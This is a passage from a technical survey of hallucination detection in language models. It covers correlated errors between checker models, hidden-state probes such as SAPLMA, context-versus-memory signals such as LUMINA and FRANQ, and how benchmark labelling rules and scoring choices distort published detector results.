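Other studies report very different rates of shared errors, but the rates have different denominators. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same wrong answer every time, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The first figure includes questions that the second model answered correctly, while the second covers only models that were already wrong and had a short list of options to choose from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) puts chance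 agreement between wrong answers at one in three when there are three wrong options, but found that real models agreed more often than that, and accurate models more often than weak ones.

The 9.6% figure is more relevant to someone choosing a checker, and it is encouraging. In all of Tan and colleagues' tests, adding signals from a second model's hidden states improved the detection of identical errors. A second model's word probabilities can also help. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how improbable an answer's words were to a second model. On a large multiple-choice exam, this predicted errors better than the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs.

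Adding many more models helps less. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not identify which one. The vote did worse than the best model partly because the models shared errors and partly because weaker models' votes counted as much as the best one's. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a panel of nine leading judges provides about as much information as two independent judges. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, the usual formula for the number of independent votes is 9/(1 + 8ρ), which equals two when ρ is about 0.44.

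An operator can find some shared errors without knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false statement in ten pairs, and in six of those ten, both also accept the true statement. The operator can detect those six shared errors from the contradictions alone, and so knows that the shared error rate is at least 6%.

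In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, so its verdicts are consistent, just as correct ones would be. In the models' written verdicts, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. Errors caused by outdated knowledge are likely to be among those that contradictions don't expose. Two models trained on data from 2025 would both accept "No more than twenty countries use the euro" and reject "More than twenty countries use the euro", even if they came from different companies. A model trained a year later could catch the mistake.

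## Reading signals of error inside the model

Anyone who runs a language model on their own hardware can look at the numbers it calculates while it writes an answer. If those numbers tend to differ between true and false statements, a detector could flag an error without running a search or asking the question again.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states. Building one takes four steps:

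1. Have the model answer many questions, and save the hidden state h of each token at a chosen layer.
2. Label the answers, or the individual tokens, as sound or hallucinated.
3. Fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that p = σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for hallucinations and close to 0 for everything else. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, so z = 2 gives 0.88 and z = −2 gives 0.12.
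4. Test the probe on answers that it did not see in training.

Once trained, a simple probe like this adds almost no computation. The labels in step 2 determine what it detects. Training on labels for whether the context supports the output produces a faithfulness detector, while training on labels for factual correctness produces an attempt at a truth detector.

The two-worlds argument still limits the second kind, because a model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text it processes, and neither of these changes when a fact changes.

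### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained an early probe for truth called SAPLMA. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and swapping in a value from another row gives the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each sentence through a language model and trained a small neural network to classify the sentence as true or false from the model's hidden states. They always tested the network on a topic left out of its training.

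With Llama 2 7B, SAPLMA was right 83% of the time on average, and its accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. With OPT-6.7B, an older model, it was right 71% of the time. When OPT was shown five labelled examples and asked directly, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

SAPLMA did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and rose to between 65% and 71% after the researchers used some of those sentences to adjust its threshold. GPT-4 judged 84% of the sentences correctly from the text alone. An operator in 2023 could therefore check a model's statements more accurately by asking a stronger model than by reading the weaker model's hidden states.

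### Flagging names and dates as the model writes them

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score every token of a long answer to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. To get training labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet find the entities in each answer and search the web for evidence about them.

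Often only part of a labelled phrase is wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". Training therefore starts by scoring all the tokens and gradually shifts towards the highest-scoring token in each phrase. When in use, the probe also gives each entity the score of its highest-scoring token.

The researchers tried a plain linear probe and a version with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

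| Test data | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia questions | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes. Penalising such changes during training nearly eliminated them in Llama 3.1 8B but slightly lowered AUROC.

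On the long factual answers, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the invented entities and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If one entity in ten is invented, that means 72 correct flags and 90 false alarms per 1,000 entities, a precision of 44%. Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and output "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. When this reduced hallucinations substantially, it also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

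Some of the unreliability comes from the labels. When the researchers planted errors in 100 Wikipedia-based passages, their labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The system also labelled an entity as hallucinated when the search was inconclusive, so the probe partly learned to flag names that are hard to confirm online.

Another weakness is that a claim can be false even when every entity in it is real. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" names a real person and a real city, but the relation between them is wrong.

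### Whether probes read truth or recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that some errors expose what probes detect, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama lived and worked in Chicago, so his name often appears near the city's in training text. A model that gives this answer is recalling a real association, just as it would be when giving a correct one. (The paper's own example of a correct completion, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. He taught there.) If hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, a probe will classify this error as a fact.

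The researchers call it an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination is a wrong answer that depends little on what the model has learned about the subject, such as "Portland" for the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston.

To separate associated from unassociated hallucinations, the researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 sentences based on facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. This produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

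They then trained and tested detectors separately on each type of error, using correct answers as the comparison each time. The first three detectors in the table are probes, and the figures are AUROC scores.

| What the detector reads | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
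| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject's Wikipedia article | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The most informative result may be in the last row. Page views contain no information about the answer, yet they separate unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the probes do. A detector can therefore score well on these errors just by recognising obscure subjects.

Training a model to refuse produced a similar pattern. After learning to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that type. It declined only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly.

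Associated errors were a minority overall, but they were more common for well-known subjects. For the most-viewed group, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. Users probably ask about these subjects most often.

The experiment covers only short completions by two small models. The attention probe's result also follows partly from the sorting method, which used attention to the subject. A score of 0.69 is well short of reliable, but it is above chance, so the hidden states contain some information that distinguishes associated errors from facts.

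### Evidence for a truth signal

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that linear probes trained on one kind of true and false statement worked on most other kinds, but failed on some types of lying, including sycophancy. A probe trained on all the kinds together performed well. The paper concludes that some directions in a model's hidden states track truth in general, while others track it only in particular domains.

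*Inside-Out* (2025) compared the answers models can produce with those that can be identified from their internal states. For 9% of questions, a score based on internal states ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate, even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Recall alone does not easily explain this. The mathematics results from Obeso and colleagues also suggest a broader signal, because probes trained on entities still detected wrong solutions.

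Kim and colleagues found that, among uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal states were the best at detecting persistent errors, which a model makes however the question is phrased. This result is hard to interpret because such errors can come from a model having learned nothing useful about the subject, and Cheang and colleagues agree that probes detect that kind of ignorance.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A signal inside the model can only track what the model learned as true. It can help when the model has learned the right answer but gives a different one, as in a lie or the cases from *Inside-Out*, but not when the model learned a falsehood or a fact that has since changed. The evidence supports a general but limited signal of this kind. High scores on ordinary test sets overstate it, because those sets can contain many errors that a detector could flag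 by detecting that the subject is unfamiliar to the model.

### The Scientist QA comparison

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test, Scientist QA, in which models often answer wrongly despite having the facts they need. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until the question adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity.

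Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low thinking setting, chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time when the prompt gave only the two scientists' names. In 61% of those errors, it had correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact for both scientists. When the prompt included their profiles, its error rate fell to 0.17%.

The researchers then tested whether detectors could find the errors of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The last column covers only questions where they had confirmed that the model knew the relevant fact about each scientist.

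| Detector | Type | AUROC, full set | AUROC, facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | internal states | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| Aiersilan-style probe | internal states | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| ICR Probe | internal states | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| SelfCheckGPT | uncertainty | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| SeSE | uncertainty | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| Semantic entropy | uncertainty | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | supplied profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
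| MiniCheck, contrastive | supplied profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

MiniCheck is a small model that checks claims against documents. On the full set, its one-sided version did clearly better than every detector that used no evidence, and its contrastive version made almost no ranking mistakes. The three internal-state detectors were weak, though two of them beat all the uncertainty methods.

Hu and colleagues point out that this comparison between methods is not fair. They gave MiniCheck the scientists' complete profiles after Llama had answered, and the questions came from such profiles. MiniCheck therefore did not have to search for evidence, and the evidence recall r, in the terms used earlier, was 1. If a retriever found the right profile only half the time, MiniCheck's 0.809 would fall to about 0.65 under the formula for a detector that flags or passes answers, no better than SAPLMA. The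 comparison shows how valuable the right evidence is once a checker has it, but it doesn't measure how well a search-based checker would do.

In the last column, the Aiersilan-style probe slightly outperformed the one-sided evidence check where the model knew the facts. This fits the idea that internal signals are most useful when the model contains the right answer.

### Whether an answer comes from the context or from memory

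Internal signals can also help detect closed-domain hallucinations. In an early test of this, the HalluRAG experiment, Ridder and Schilling paired each question about recent events with two prompts, one containing the Wikipedia passage that answers it and one containing only unrelated text. They saved the model's internal states for each sentence of its response and trained small neural networks on these states to recognise hallucinated sentences.

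On balanced data, where guessing gives 50%, the networks averaged 60% to 66% accuracy for Llama 2 7B and 67% to 75% for Mistral 7B. Training separate networks for answerable and unanswerable prompts raised accuracy for Llama to 75% to 78% on answerable prompts and 82% to 87% on unanswerable ones. For Mistral, accuracy on unanswerable prompts was almost 100%. The unanswerable prompts are an easier task than they sound, because the network mainly has to detect whether the model output "I don't know".

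Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, measure more directly where each token comes from, without training a classifier. LUMINA combines two quantities:

- **Use of the context, E.** The model predicts the next token once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones. E is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If swapping the documents changes little, the context contributed little.
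- **Use of internal knowledge, I.** Researchers can convert the hidden state at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. If the final choice becomes likely only in the late layers, LUMINA takes this as a sign that the model was adding stored knowledge along the way, and I is high.

The score for a token is λI − (1 − λ)E, with λ normally set to 0.5, and the score for an answer is the average over its tokens. In the Ebola example, where the context gives the year but not the month, "December" should have a low E because nothing in the documents favours it. LUMINA would tend to flag the month, as any faithfulness detector should, even though it is correct.

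The table compares the AUROC of LUMINA and a much simpler measure, the model's average uncertainty about each token. HalluRAG has no answers from Llama 3 8B.

| Answering model | LUMINA, RAGTruth | Uncertainty, RAGTruth | LUMINA, HalluRAG | Uncertainty, HalluRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.768 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.745 | 0.707 | – | – |
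| Mistral 7B | 0.769 | 0.761 | 0.990 | 0.919 |

LUMINA was always ahead, but in two cases by less than 0.01. Its scores may be higher on HalluRAG because the questions there are about events after the models' training, so the models should rarely already know the facts stated in the context. When a model does already know such a fact, swapping the documents changes little, and a faithful answer can look like one from memory.

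Yeh and colleagues assume that the retrieved documents are correct, relevant and sufficient. They relaxed this assumption by deleting up to 30% of the sentences, and performance held up for three of the four models. But this tests the effect of missing evidence, not false evidence. A model that copies "twenty" from an outdated page about the euro is relying heavily on its context, so LUMINA would tend to rate the false answer as unlikely to be a hallucination.

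Internal signals can also miss contradictions of the context. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) tested a detector that compares the model's internal representations of the answer with those of the input. On RAGTruth, the detector found 76% to 83% of unsupported additions but only 16% to 18% of conflicts with the source, probably because a changed detail still resembles the original while an added one resembles nothing in the input. A detector based on entailment is probably the better choice for catching a wrong date in an otherwise accurate sentence.

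### Access, transfer and labels

Companies that sell access to closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, don't give customers the hidden states. The companies could run probes themselves, but a customer has to run the finished answer through a separate open model and read that model's hidden states instead. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, did this for RAG answers from six models, including GPT-4. Their detectors reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth, and an open model with 0.5 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 9 billion. The detectors also used a score from Vectara's text-based detector, so the result does not come from internal states alone.

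Size may matter more when the aim is to judge truth. Obeso and colleagues found that a model's probe also worked on answers written by other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on the model's own answers. Probes did better when the model reading the answer was larger, and worse when a larger model had written the answer, perhaps because the reading model had not learned the facts involved.

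An operator who switches reading models also needs a new probe. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which likewise reads answers through a separate model, notes that a probe fitted to one model's hidden states can't be applied to another's.

Probes often do worse on unfamiliar material. Ridder and Schilling's networks fell to between 50% and 53% accuracy for Llama 2 7B when moved from HalluRAG to RAGTruth. Singh and colleagues' general detectors dropped from about 0.81 on RAGTruth to between 0.73 and 0.77 on a collection they had not been trained on. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

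High scores on standard benchmarks can therefore mislead. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000 for a linear probe on four test sets, but a probe in the same style scored 0.646 on the full Scientist QA set. One of the four sets was HaluEval, whose artificial false answers are easy to recognise. Singh and colleagues' detectors all scored at least 0.997 on it.

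Some internal scores need no training, but they detect some kinds of error less reliably than others. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that two such scores detected irrelevant answers with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96. For the most severe factual errors, the best score reached an AUROC of 0.92 in mathematics but only 0.75 in history, and a different score was best in each subject. An operator who relied on one of these scores might mostly catch irrelevant answers.

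To judge truth in a new field, an operator will therefore usually need answers from that field that people or a search engine have already labelled by checking them against outside evidence. The probe can then judge new answers without a search for each question.

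## Combining the checks and testing a detector

One system can use both a context check and the answering model's own knowledge to estimate whether a claim is true.

### FRANQ

Fadeeva and colleagues collected claims labelled for both truth and support in order to test such a system, a detector called FRANQ. It starts from an identity in probability theory:

P(true) = P(faithful) · P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) · P(true | unfaithful)

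For long answers, FRANQ estimates the terms as follows:

- **P(faithful)** is the claim's AlignScore, which measures how well the retrieved passages support it.
- **P(true | faithful)** comes from the probability that the answering model gave to the claim's words with the passages in its prompt.
- **P(true | unfaithful)** comes from the probability that the same model gives to the same words after FRANQ removes the passages. If a claim did not come from the passages, it came from parametric knowledge, so the passages would only distort the estimate.

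The probability of a claim's wording can't be used directly as the probability that the claim is true, because a long claim gets a low wording probability just for having many words. FRANQ therefore uses labelled claims to learn a conversion from wording probability to probability of truth, in which a higher wording probability never gives a lower probability of truth. The main version learns one conversion from supported claims and another from unsupported ones.

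The probabilities in the next table are invented. The context for the Ebola question gives only the year 2019, and the context for the euro question is the outdated page.

| Claim | P(faithful) | P(true, if faithful) | P(true, if unfaithful) | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved Ervebo in December 2019 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| The FDA approved Ervebo in March 2019 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
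| Twenty countries use the euro | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first result is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.285 + 0.56 ≈ 0.85. A context check alone would give both months the same score, but FRANQ scores them differently, provided the model has learned the right month. FRANQ gives the false claim about the euro the best score of the three, because the page supports the claim and the model learned the same outdated number.

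The researchers compared FRANQ with seven simpler methods, including AlignScore alone and word probabilities with and without the passages. For Llama 3B, they used 600 of the 1,782 claims for training. The table shows how well each method found false claims in long answers. Between 5% and 6% of the claims were false, so guessing would give an average precision of about 0.06.

| Answering model | Average precision, best simpler method | Average precision, FRANQ | Rejection ratio, best simpler method | Rejection ratio, FRANQ |
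|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.117 | 0.140 | 0.207 | 0.223 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.162 | 0.173 | 0.258 | 0.354 |
| Llama 8B | 0.102 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.184 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.112 | 0.090 | 0.216 | 0.208 |

FRANQ did better on both measures for two models, better on one for Llama 8B and worse on both for Gemma. A version that learns its conversions from all claims together did far better on Gemma (0.150 and 0.401), but it was worse than guessing on Llama 8B (0.043 and −0.047). An operator could not have known in advance which version to choose. The test sets for Gemma and Llama 8B contained only about 25 to 30 false claims each, so small differences on them mean little.

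For short answers, FRANQ measures how much repeated answers vary, using semantic entropy for supported answers and a related measure for unsupported ones. Its average precision was only 0.002 to 0.022 higher than that of the best other method.

FRANQ looked more useful in the test with altered passages, where ranking answers by AlignScore was no better than chance. FRANQ's rejection ratio was 0.478, compared with 0.447 for semantic entropy. But the researchers changed how FRANQ judged supported answers for this test. They used the word probabilities the model assigns without the passages, because that worked best on altered text. An operator who doesn't know that the passages are wrong would have no particular reason to make this change.

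FRANQ added 1.7 seconds to short answers that took 2.2 seconds to write. It needs the model's word probabilities and a few hundred labelled claims, but no search.

### A cheaper way to use search

FRANQ has no evidence beyond the passages and the model. An operator who wants outside evidence, but can't afford to search for every claim, can run the checks in sequence:

1. Check every claim against the context.
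2. Search for evidence on each claim that the context contradicts or does not support.
3. Draw a random sample of the supported claims and check them against independent sources.

The earlier example of 100 claims shows what this would catch. The context supports 75 of the claims, of which 70 are true and 5 are false. Of the other 25, 15 are true and 10 are false. Suppose the context check makes no mistakes and the search gives the hypothetical results below.

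| Step | Claims checked | Result | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context check | 100 | flags 25 claims | 5 false claims that the context supports |
| Search | 25 | rejects 7 false claims and confirms 10 true ones | 1 false claim confirmed, 1 true claim rejected, 2 false and 4 true claims unsettled |
| Audit | 15 of the 75 supported claims | finds 1 false claim on average | 4 false claims on average |

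The sequence compares 40 claims with outside evidence instead of 100. If the system labels the six unsettled claims "unconfirmed", users still receive six false claims without a warning: the five from the context and the one that the search wrongly confirmed.

The audit usually comes too late for those users, so its main value is in repairing the collection. A sample of 15 has a 68% chance of including at least one of the five false claims, and if all five came from the same outdated page, correcting that page would prevent the error in later answers. A random sample also lets the operator estimate the share of supported claims that are false. If none of 300 sampled claims is false, the operator can be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%.

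In practice, a context check will sometimes accept claims that the context does not support. The audit can catch these too, so the auditor should record whether each error came from the source or the detector. The search step can also expose bad sources when it confirms a claim that the context contradicts.

The saving shrinks as more claims lack support, so an operator would save much less on answers like those in the FRANQ data, where more than half of the claims did. If there are too many claims to search for, the operator could use FRANQ's estimate for unsupported claims to start with those least likely to be true, but errors to which the model assigns a high probability would then come last.

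### Why one score can mislead

An operator choosing a detector for any of these steps will probably start with published scores. Belikova and Rykov write such a score as S(d; B), where d is the detector and B is the benchmark. B includes the mix of examples, how the hallucinations arose, the unit that annotators labelled, the available labels, the rule for assigning them and the formula for the score. Changing any of these can change the score even if the detector stays the same.

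Suppose an answer says the FDA approved Ervebo in March 2019, and a detector marks "March" where the annotator marked "March 2019". The detector scores 0 if the boundaries must be identical. It scores 0.67 on an F1 based on shared characters, since it marked five of the ten characters and nothing else. It scores 1 if its mark only has to lie inside the annotator's.

In one example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scored from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the annotation unit was characters, words, entities or sentences, each with its usual scoring formula. The formula they propose can also give misleading scores. It gives full credit for marks inside the annotated text, so, as they show, a detector could get a perfect score by marking a single character in each error.

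The labeling rule can matter even more. Valjakka and colleagues measured this with their 900 answers to questions with short reference answers. They told language models to label an answer as hallucinated either if the reference did not support all of it, or only if it contained a contradiction or a false claim. The table shows the share of answers labeled "hallucinated". The human annotator judged factual correctness.

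| Answers written by | Human | GPT-5.4, support rule | GPT-5.4, correctness rule | Claude Opus 4.7, support rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 81% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 79% | 38% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 99% | 59% | 54% |

Under the support rule, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinated. An AUROC based on those labels would depend on how a detector happened to score the other three. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same instruction, came much closer to the human labels, apparently because it accepted correct details missing from the reference. Someone who reads only that "a frontier model labelled the answers" therefore can't tell what the labels mean.

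Cohen's κ measures agreement with the human labels, and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For GPT-5.4, κ was between 0.02 and 0.31 under the support rule and between 0.62 and 0.78 under the correctness rule. Two human annotators reached 0.81. A strict NLI model did about as badly as GPT-5.4 at its worst, and 98% to 99% of its errors were answers it wrongly labelled as hallucinated.

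Two further tests suggest that the rule was the cause. Removing the extra details from answers cut the false-alarm rate from 53% to 23%, while reorganising GPT-5-mini's instructions without changing the rule did not measurably improve agreement. But the correctness rule did not help every judge. Under it, Llama 3 8B agreed less with the human labels for two of the three answering models because it missed many false answers.

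### The same detectors on different tasks

Even with one labelling procedure, detectors' scores vary widely by task. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with answers from four models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and they excluded the abstentions. The table gives AUROC for some detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA and PRISM are trained probes, perplexity measures how improbable the answer's words were, and EigenScore measures how much the model's internal states vary across repeated answers.

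| Detector | Questions | RAG | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| PRISM | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

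EigenScore was the best of the 16 detectors on code but close to chance on summaries. SAPLMA was excellent on tool use and mediocre on summaries. Results also changed with the answering model. PRISM's AUROC on RAG answers fell from 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.60 for Qwen3 8B.

Here "hallucination" includes wrong requests to software (the tool-use column) and programs that don't work as required (the code column). Neither error is a false claim about the world or a departure from a document, so a high average across the columns is weak evidence that a detector can catch false or unfaithful statements. The comparison also favours the trained probes, since Li and colleagues trained them on 60% of each dataset and tested them on other examples from the same dataset. None of the 16 detectors searches for evidence.

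### Legal research tools

Some tests grade support and truth separately. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal queries to three commercial RAG tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. An answer was correct if it was relevant and contained nothing false. A correct answer was grounded if it cited valid legal authority for its main points, ungrounded if it cited none, and misgrounded if the cited source did not support it or did not apply. The researchers classed incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and classed refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

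| Tool | Correct and grounded | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | about 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 19% | 62% | about 1 in 6 |

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI stated the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current law. The case it cited was real and no court had overturned it, but it relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A context-only detector could well have accepted the answer, because the retrieved case described the old rule.

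Other answers departed from the source. Westlaw's tool reported that the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that collateral counts as a return of part of a loan, when the Court held the opposite. A context check could catch that mistake if it had the relevant passage from the judgment.

Magesh and colleagues graded groundedness only for correct answers, so we can't tell from their study how many false answers repeated a bad source and how many misread a good one. Their definition of "grounded" is also stricter than "faithful", since an answer that accurately reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction counts as misgrounded.

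These results describe products from early 2024. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study outdated and says it is no guide to what current tools can do. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises caution, but reports that a court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief shows that errors still occurred, but a single case can't show how often. Both articles are commentaries and report no new tests.

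### The FACTS benchmarks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released FACTS, a set of benchmarks that score models separately on answers from a supplied document, from memory and with a search engine. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 models current at the time. The overall score below is an average that also includes questions about images.

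| Model | With a document | From memory | With search | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 52.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% | 45.9% |

OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same overall score, but Gemini scored nearly twice as high as o3 when given a document, and o3 scored nearly twice as high as Gemini from memory. By these scores, Gemini is the better choice for a RAG system and o3 for a quiz assistant. The document and memory scores come from different questions, so the gap between Gemini's 69.9% with a document and 30.7% from memory does not measure how much a document helps.

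The scores for answering from memory count an abstention as a failure, just like a false answer. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of those questions and so gave false answers to only about 16%. Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly twice as accurate but declined only 14%, so it gave false answers to roughly 55%. GPT-5 mini therefore did much better on open-domain hallucination.

The document score measures faithfulness. An answer passes if it properly addresses the request and the prompt supports every claim that needs support, so an answer that is faithful to a mistaken document passes too. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade the answers. On 320 answers that people had also rated, their accuracy was 76% and 72%. Accepting every answer would have been right 79% of the time but caught none of the 68 ungrounded answers. The published rates imply that Gemini caught 33 of these and wrongly rejected 42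 of the 252 grounded answers, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. A difference of a few points between two models' document scores may therefore come from grading errors.

### What a detector's report should state

Anyone publishing results for a detector should name the reference used to label the answers, such as the retrieved passages, a dated copy of Wikipedia or the web on a given day. They should also give the exact rule for labeling claims that are true but unsupported. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking automatic labels against a small set of human labels. The human labelers have to apply the same rule.

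If the detector reads retrieved passages, readers also need the evidence recall r and the share m of claims for which the retriever returned a false or outdated passage. They can then trace a weak result to the retriever or the detector.

Finally, the report should give results for each combination of support and truth. The next table does this for an invented detector and the same 100 claims.

| | True | False |
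|---|---|---|
| Supported by the context | 4 of 70 flagged | 0 of 5 flagged |
| Not supported by the context | 13 of 15 flagged | 9 of 10 flagged |

The detector flags 26 claims, and its performance could be reported for either kind of hallucination. For closed-domain hallucination, its precision is 22/26, or 85%, and its recall is 22/25, or 88%. For open-domain hallucination, the same flags give a precision of 9/26, or 35%, and a recall of 9/15, or 60%.

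The detector flagged none of the five supported but false claims, but with so few claims, that result is consistent with a true flag rate as high as 45%. A tester would need many more such claims, and could perhaps create them by planting errors in documents.

Operators can use these four rates to estimate how the detector would do on their own mix of claims. Suppose another service has older documents, so its context supports 55 true and 20 false claims, while the unsupported claims stay the same. If the flag rates hold, recall for closed-domain hallucination remains 88%, but recall for open-domain hallucination falls to 9/30, or 30%.
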